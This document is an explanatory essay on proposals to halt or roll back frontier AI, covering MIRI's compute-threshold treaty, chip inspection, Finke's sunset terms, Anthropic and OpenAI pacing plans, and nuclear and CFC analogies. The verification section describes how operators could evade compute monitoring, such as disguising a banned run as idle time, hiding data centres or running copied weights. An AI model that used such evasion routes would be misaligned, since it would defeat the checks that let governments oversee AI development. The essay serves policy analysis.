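Governments cannot weigh a model as the IAEA weighed South Africa's uranium, so most ideas for verification start with the hardware. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. MIRI's draft would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

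Under the draft, governments would first find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

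The figure of 16 makes sense arithmetically. An H100 can do about 989 trillion of these operations a second, so 16 can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft counts chips connected by a fast network as one cluster, which makes it harder to spread a banned run over many small sites.

Inspectors could also examine a data centre's records, as the IAEA did at South Africa's enrichment plant, and compare what the equipment could have done with what the operator declared. A hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 4 per cent of that, and an operator could pass it off as idle time or a failed job. Inspectors would therefore have to look at what the chips were doing as well as the totals. For runs that need approval, the draft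 also allows only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

Devices inside the chips might one day report this automatically, but they are at an early stage. Until they work, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have constant physical access, which could expose trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because of the same concern. The treaty still has no inspectors, and it took defectors to reveal that the Soviet Union had been breaking it.

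Counting chips would miss several things. A government might hide a data centre, although its electricity use could reveal it. Someone might copy existing weights and run them on ordinary rented machines. Researchers might find methods that need far less computing power. The table shows what would happen to the 16-chip limit if methods kept becoming about three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues take from Ho's work at Epoch AI.

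| Years of progress | FLOP needed for what 10²⁴ achieves today | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, a small uninspected cluster could do in nine days what the treaty had banned. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold. A method that did not use neural networks might need so few chips that counting them would be pointless.

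For these reasons the draft also bans research that would make general models stronger. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This seems the weakest part of the scheme, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Secrecy can also backfire. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission around 1939. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Under an AI treaty, inspectors might use a similar drop in publications to decide where to look.

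### Would any proposal undo existing capability?

The leading proposals would mostly stop AI capabilities from growing further. MIRI's draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Members would forbid training new models above a computing limit, which is lower than the amount used to train some models that anyone can already download, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Current models could stay in use. Members would also limit further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, which would restrict improvement without removing existing capabilities.

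Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive checks. Their treaty could restrain development but would come too late to roll back such a model. A limit on training could still support a rollback if governments attempted one, because nobody could lawfully repeat a deleted model's original training run. Better training methods would weaken that protection.

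The draft's voting rules have a similar weakness. The United States and China would each have a veto on an executive council, so neither could relax the limits alone. But a fixed limit allows stronger models every year as methods improve, so the council would have to keep lowering it, and either country could veto that. As with DDT, the default would favour whoever wanted less control. The treaty's director-general could tighten the limit at once in an emergency, but either country could block the change after thirty days.

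Finke assumes a similar limit on computing power and asks how it should end. Most of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed include rules for how a dissatisfied member can leave, but none sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for letting developers train larger models. These would address AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Systems as capable as today's would probably stay unrestricted throughout.

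Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the quickest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The landmine ban's longer notice period did not stop five countries from leaving. Finke also expects little punishment for cheating beyond a damaged reputation, which makes his agreement easier to join and to abandon.

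Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse on a fixed date could spend the five years preparing. If better methods alone brought a threefold gain each year, by the end they would have the same effect as about 240 times as much computing power. Capability could then jump if the limit were lifted all at once. Finke would raise the limit gradually, but his fallback of simply ending the agreement would allow that jump.

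The companies' own proposals are milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers should slow their gains so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for an American law. Under these principles, developers would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and officials or licensed auditors would test the models. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one.

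Amodei's principles also include the closest thing to a rollback power. Mynavi News reports that officials could stop a company from releasing a model, or from training and using it internally, if the risk to society was unacceptable. If this power covered models already on sale, it would give orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June a regular legal basis, though it would work only for hosted models.

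OpenAI published its answer hours later. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want a movable ceiling on how much smarter than people an AI may become. A company would have to prove that it could reliably protect against the risks at one level before moving to the next. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the article's Chinese edition, explains that OpenAI would track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. A ceiling above human level would not restrict any present model. The statement does not specify what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

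Some critics think all of this falls short. Lifland (2026) responds for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that only many years of slower development could make the risks very small. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would restart as slowly as it could without losing.

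The disagreement is mostly about how long safety will take. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the safety work needs longer than that, a slowdown in one country would use up the lead before the work was done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's view is no easier to prove, since nobody has made a superintelligence safe or can say how many years it would take. His policy at least allows for the more dangerous error, which is underestimating that time.

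### Is nuclear history a good guide?

MIRI modelled its preamble on the NPT's, and many other proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The main objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that a bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions can. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima settled within a day how dangerous nuclear weapons were. These objections apply especially to an "IAEA for AI", the best-known proposal modeled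 on nuclear controls. Several works also mention that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement.

Comparing chips with uranium avoids some of these problems, since chips are physical and few companies make them. But chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. Model weights are also unlike any nuclear material, because a thief can run them on rented computers, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

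Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. One policy that failed was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They add that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

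The defence is fair, but the review probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. Hatz selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so their authors already thought it worth studying, and several of the sharpest critics wrote in magazines outside the sample. In the work most relevant to rollback, a 2023 study, Baker argues that verifying compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods in advance. His conclusion concerns future training and offers little help with existing model weights.

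The phase-out of CFCs may be a closer guide than nuclear weapons to ending the use of AI that people already have, because private companies were selling CFCs to customers who liked them. But general AI has no full substitute, and outsiders cannot detect the copying of a model by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions.

### What firms and governments accepted by December 2026

Developers have become more willing to slow down, on their own terms. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's behaviour, and was not responding to an incident. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic has moved dozens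 of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred more. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research into stronger ones.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else had seen the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October share prospectus, and the commentator accepts that the delay was probably real because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The six-week delay affected the training of a future model and took nothing away from users of the existing ones.

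A company gives up more when it holds back a finished model. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This restraint still came before general release, but it is better evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety.

A slowdown can also suit the companies. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would give investors a clearer path to profit. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Self-interest does not make the developers' support worthless, since DuPont also supported limits on CFCs partly for commercial reasons. But it suggests that they will accept slower growth more readily than withdrawing products that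 already earn money.

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which could treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Voluntary pauses also have a poor record. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, but Issues in Science and Technology argues that public rules mattered more. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held months of hearings before passing its own law in 1977, and biotechnology companies later flourished there.

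Governments have done less. Amodei welcomes a White House accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, and a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents, but neither requires anyone to withdraw a model. President Trump remains sceptical of calls to slow down. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's leading lobbyists promised to revise it after a dispute over whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in many areas.
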